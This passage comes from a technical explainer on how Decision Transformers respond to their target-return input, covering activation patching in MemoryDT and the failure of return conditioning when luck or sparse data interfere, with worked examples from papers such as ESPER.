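MemoryDT's preference for turning left over right was −5.096 in the unpatched run and −0.066 in the donor run, so the patch that restored 87% of the difference moved the preference to about −0.72. Bloom labels the donor run as a target of 0 and the unpatched run as 0.90. Earlier in the same post, though, the model has no clear preference at 0.90 and a strong preference for right at 0, so the labels may be reversed.

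In any case, two targets aren't enough to distinguish the four views, and *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* leaves a proper study of the target to future work.

### Finding where control is lost

Suppose that a model responds to its target, but too weakly. Let $z$ be an internal coordinate that carries the target, such as the position along the direction a probe found, and let $B$ be some measure of behaviour, such as a robot's speed. For small changes in the target $R$,

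$$\frac{\Delta B}{\Delta R} = \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta R} \times \frac{\Delta B}{\Delta z}$$

The sweep measures how far $z$ moves when the target changes. Pushing $z$ directly while the target stays fixed measures how much the behaviour depends on it. Here are two invented models:

| | Change in $z$ per unit of $R$ | Change in $B$ per unit of $z$ | Change in $B$ per unit of $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
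| Model A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Raising the target from 0.2 to 0.7 changes the behaviour by 0.04 in both models, so their response curves are identical. But in model A, the target moves the internal coordinate and later layers hardly use it. In model B, the target barely moves the coordinate, although later layers respond strongly to it.

In model B, the return needs a stronger effect on $z$, which a designer could achieve by rescaling the return or giving it a separate path, as Tanaka and colleagues did. This would be a poor choice for model A, because increasing its response tenfold through the input alone would require $z$ to move by 8 for each unit of target, probably far outside the range that later layers can handle. Model A needs further training that makes its actions depend on $z$.

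This comparison requires a sensible unit for $z$, because measuring the same coordinate in units ten times smaller would turn model A's 0.8 and 0.1 into 8 and 0.01 without changing the network. A natural unit is the usual spread of $z$ over recorded play. In that unit, the full range of targets moves $z$ by 0.8 in model A but by only 0.1 in model B, so something other than the target must account for most of the variation in model B's $z$. One candidate is the player's skill, which the network may infer from past moves. To check, the researcher could keep the target fixed, replace the past moves with a better player's, and measure how far $z$ shifts.

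The target may also affect behaviour without passing through $z$. If the product is 0.08 but the sweep shows a total effect of 0.30, the remaining 0.22 comes from other routes, so the search for internal coordinates is incomplete.

Averaging over situations can also hide an effect. In Bloom's one-layer model, a higher target has opposite effects in front of a goal and in front of an obstacle. These could cancel in an average and make an input that affects the model's behavior appear to have no effect.

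The product is reliable only for small changes. Olivieri (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, found that local sensitivities predict the effects of patches at many places in a transformer, but only within a limited range. A measurement at a target of 0.5 may therefore poorly predict the effect of raising the target to 0.9.

### Problems that inspection could reveal before deployment

Much of this testing can happen before a robot moves. Sweeping 101 targets over 1,000 recorded situations takes 101,000 runs of the network. Measuring a response curve with 100 episodes of 1,000 steps at each target takes about 10 million runs, plus a robot or a simulator.

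The most basic fault is a dead input, where changing the target changes neither the state token's vector nor the action. MemoryDT follows the same route at high and low targets until the final turn, so a sweep over randomly chosen situations could make its input look nearly dead, even though the target decides whether the agent wins.

A threshold would appear as a jump in the sweep. This matters to users because the return-to-go falls during an episode and can cross the threshold without anyone changing the target. If the network switches its way of playing at 0.5, an agent that starts with a target of 0.8 will play differently once it has earned 0.35, because its return-to-go is then 0.45. The threshold may also vary between situations, and a response curve averaged over whole episodes would blur the jump.

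If the reward input saturates, the activations would stop changing even as the target reward keeps rising. A designer could then tell users the highest setting that still has an effect, or rescale the input.

The target may also control an unintended trait. In MemoryDT, a low target seems to make the agent more erratic as well as less successful, presumably because most of the failures in its training data came from the more random version of the expert. When Bloom set the target to 0 and moved the agent off its usual route, the model spread its probability over many actions, including "drop" and "done", which have no use in this task and received effectively no probability at a target of 0.90.

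A games company that lowered the target reward to create an easier opponent could get one that plays erratically. Researchers could detect this by tracking how random the model's choices are as they vary the target. Training data that includes steady players with low scores might help to separate low scores from erratic play.

### When luck makes the target misleading

As the earlier choice between a safe move and a risky one showed, a model can encode its target perfectly and still do worse when asked for more. The reason lies in what its training asks it to learn. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what a model would do with unlimited data and no errors. Asked for a return $R$ in situation $s$, it would choose action $a$ with probability

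$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded players chose the action, and the fraction measures how much more often that action led to $R$ than play in general did. Every recorded success counts in the formula, including lucky ones.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the consequence with a gambling game. The player makes one choice among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The small gamble pays 1 half the time and otherwise costs 6, for an average of −2.5. The big gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. Suppose the data contain 300 games, with 100 for each action:

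| Action | Games that scored exactly 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 1 |
| Small gamble | 50 | −2.5 |
| Big gamble | 0 | −5 |

Of the 150 games that scored 1, a third used the small gamble. A model asked for 1 will therefore take that gamble a third of the time and earn an average of

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$$

The model could have guaranteed a score of 1 by always playing safe. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. A better reward embedding wouldn't help either, because the model already distinguishes a target of 1 from every other target.

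Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when a model trained this way can reliably hit a target. Knowing that a recorded game reached the target must not change the odds of what the environment did next:

$$P(s_t \mid \text{history}) = P(s_t \mid \text{history},\ \text{return} = R)$$

The gambling game violates this condition. The small gamble wins half the time overall, but it wins every time among the games that scored 1. A researcher can look for such mismatches in the data without examining the network's internals.

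The proposed remedy, ESPER, first trains a network to sort the recorded games into groups, penalising it if the groups can be used to predict how the environment's chance events turned out. ESPER then labels each game with its group's average return and trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on those labels. In the gambling game, the groups could be the three actions, with labels of 1, −2.5 and −5, so a target of 1 leads only to the safe action.

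In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, a standard Decision Transformer won about 60% of games at best. Increasing its training data from 250,000 frames to 5 million did not improve its results. The same kind of transformer with ESPER's labels won 30% to 80% of games, depending on the target. It also did better than the standard model at Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block one column, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the standard model's best average score as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table.

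ESPER depends on a good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with the training settings. When the environment has no randomness, it reduces to ordinary conditioning on returns.

*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* points out that a high return in the data may reflect another kind of luck, the mistakes of a weak opponent. It instead labels games with an estimate of the return against the worst-case opponent.

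### When the data can't support the target

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds under three conditions:

- The target appears in the data. From every starting situation, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of recorded games achieve it.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. After any action, the reward or the next situation differs from its usual value with probability at most $\epsilon$.
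- The target is consistent, meaning that it falls by exactly the reward received, as a return-to-go does.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 then satisfies

$$\text{target} - \text{expected return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a fully deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero, so the model's expected return is at least the target. A little randomness matters much more when the target is rare. With 10 steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise at each step, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points if half the games reach the target and 1.2 points if a tenth of them do. If only 1% do, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the 10 points available and so guarantees nothing.

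Choosing a better target can't always fix the problem. Suppose that in 100 recorded games, players chose a good action, which wins 90% of the time, in 10 games and a bad action, which wins 10% of the time, in the other 90. Each action then accounts for 9 wins, so a model conditioned on winning chooses each one half the time and wins half its games. Always choosing the good action would win 90%. The only other target in the data is losing, which makes the model choose the good action about 1% of the time.

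Rare targets cause trouble even when luck plays no part, because real data are limited. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one route through a game can earn 1 point per step and another only half a point. At each step on the better route, the recorded players keep scoring only 10% of the time. In a game of 20 steps, only the better route can earn more than 10 points, but fewer than one recorded game in 10 billion does so. A model therefore can't learn what to do at those targets from any realistic dataset. Methods that learn the value of individual moves don't need to see a complete high-scoring game.

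They found the same weakness in trained networks. In one task, a dot moved around a plane, earning 1 for each step in a central goal area and losing 1 for each step in a surrounding ring. The data came from random walks, which usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few if any had a positive return. Neither the Decision Transformer nor RvS achieved a positive return. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

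A response curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these failures from a fault in the reward input. In a small game, a researcher can use the formula above to calculate how a perfect imitator would play at each target, then compare the network with both the imitator and the target. In the gambling game, a network that earns −0.17 when given a target of 1 matches the imitator exactly, so the fault is in the labels on its training data.
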